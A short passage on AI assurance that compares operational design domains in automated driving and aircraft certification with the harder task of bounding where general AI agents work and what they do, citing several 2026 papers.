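Automated driving is in some ways a better match for general AI agents, because other drivers react to the car and no tester can list every situation it will meet. Its engineers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system must work properly, such as road types and times of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that tests should at least cover all the essential scenarios in that domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to general AI systems, which would need a new set of categories, starting with who uses the system. It compares this approach with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military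 Command and Control* (2026) points out that engineers can specify weather, road classes and speeds in advance, but that a setting with active opponents is hard to describe this way. An agent that handles email from strangers has some of the same difficulty. Cars and aircraft also act through a few physical controls, while many agents have no similar limit on how they can act. Driving therefore offers a better way to describe where an agent may work, but it doesn't solve the problem of limiting what the agent does there.
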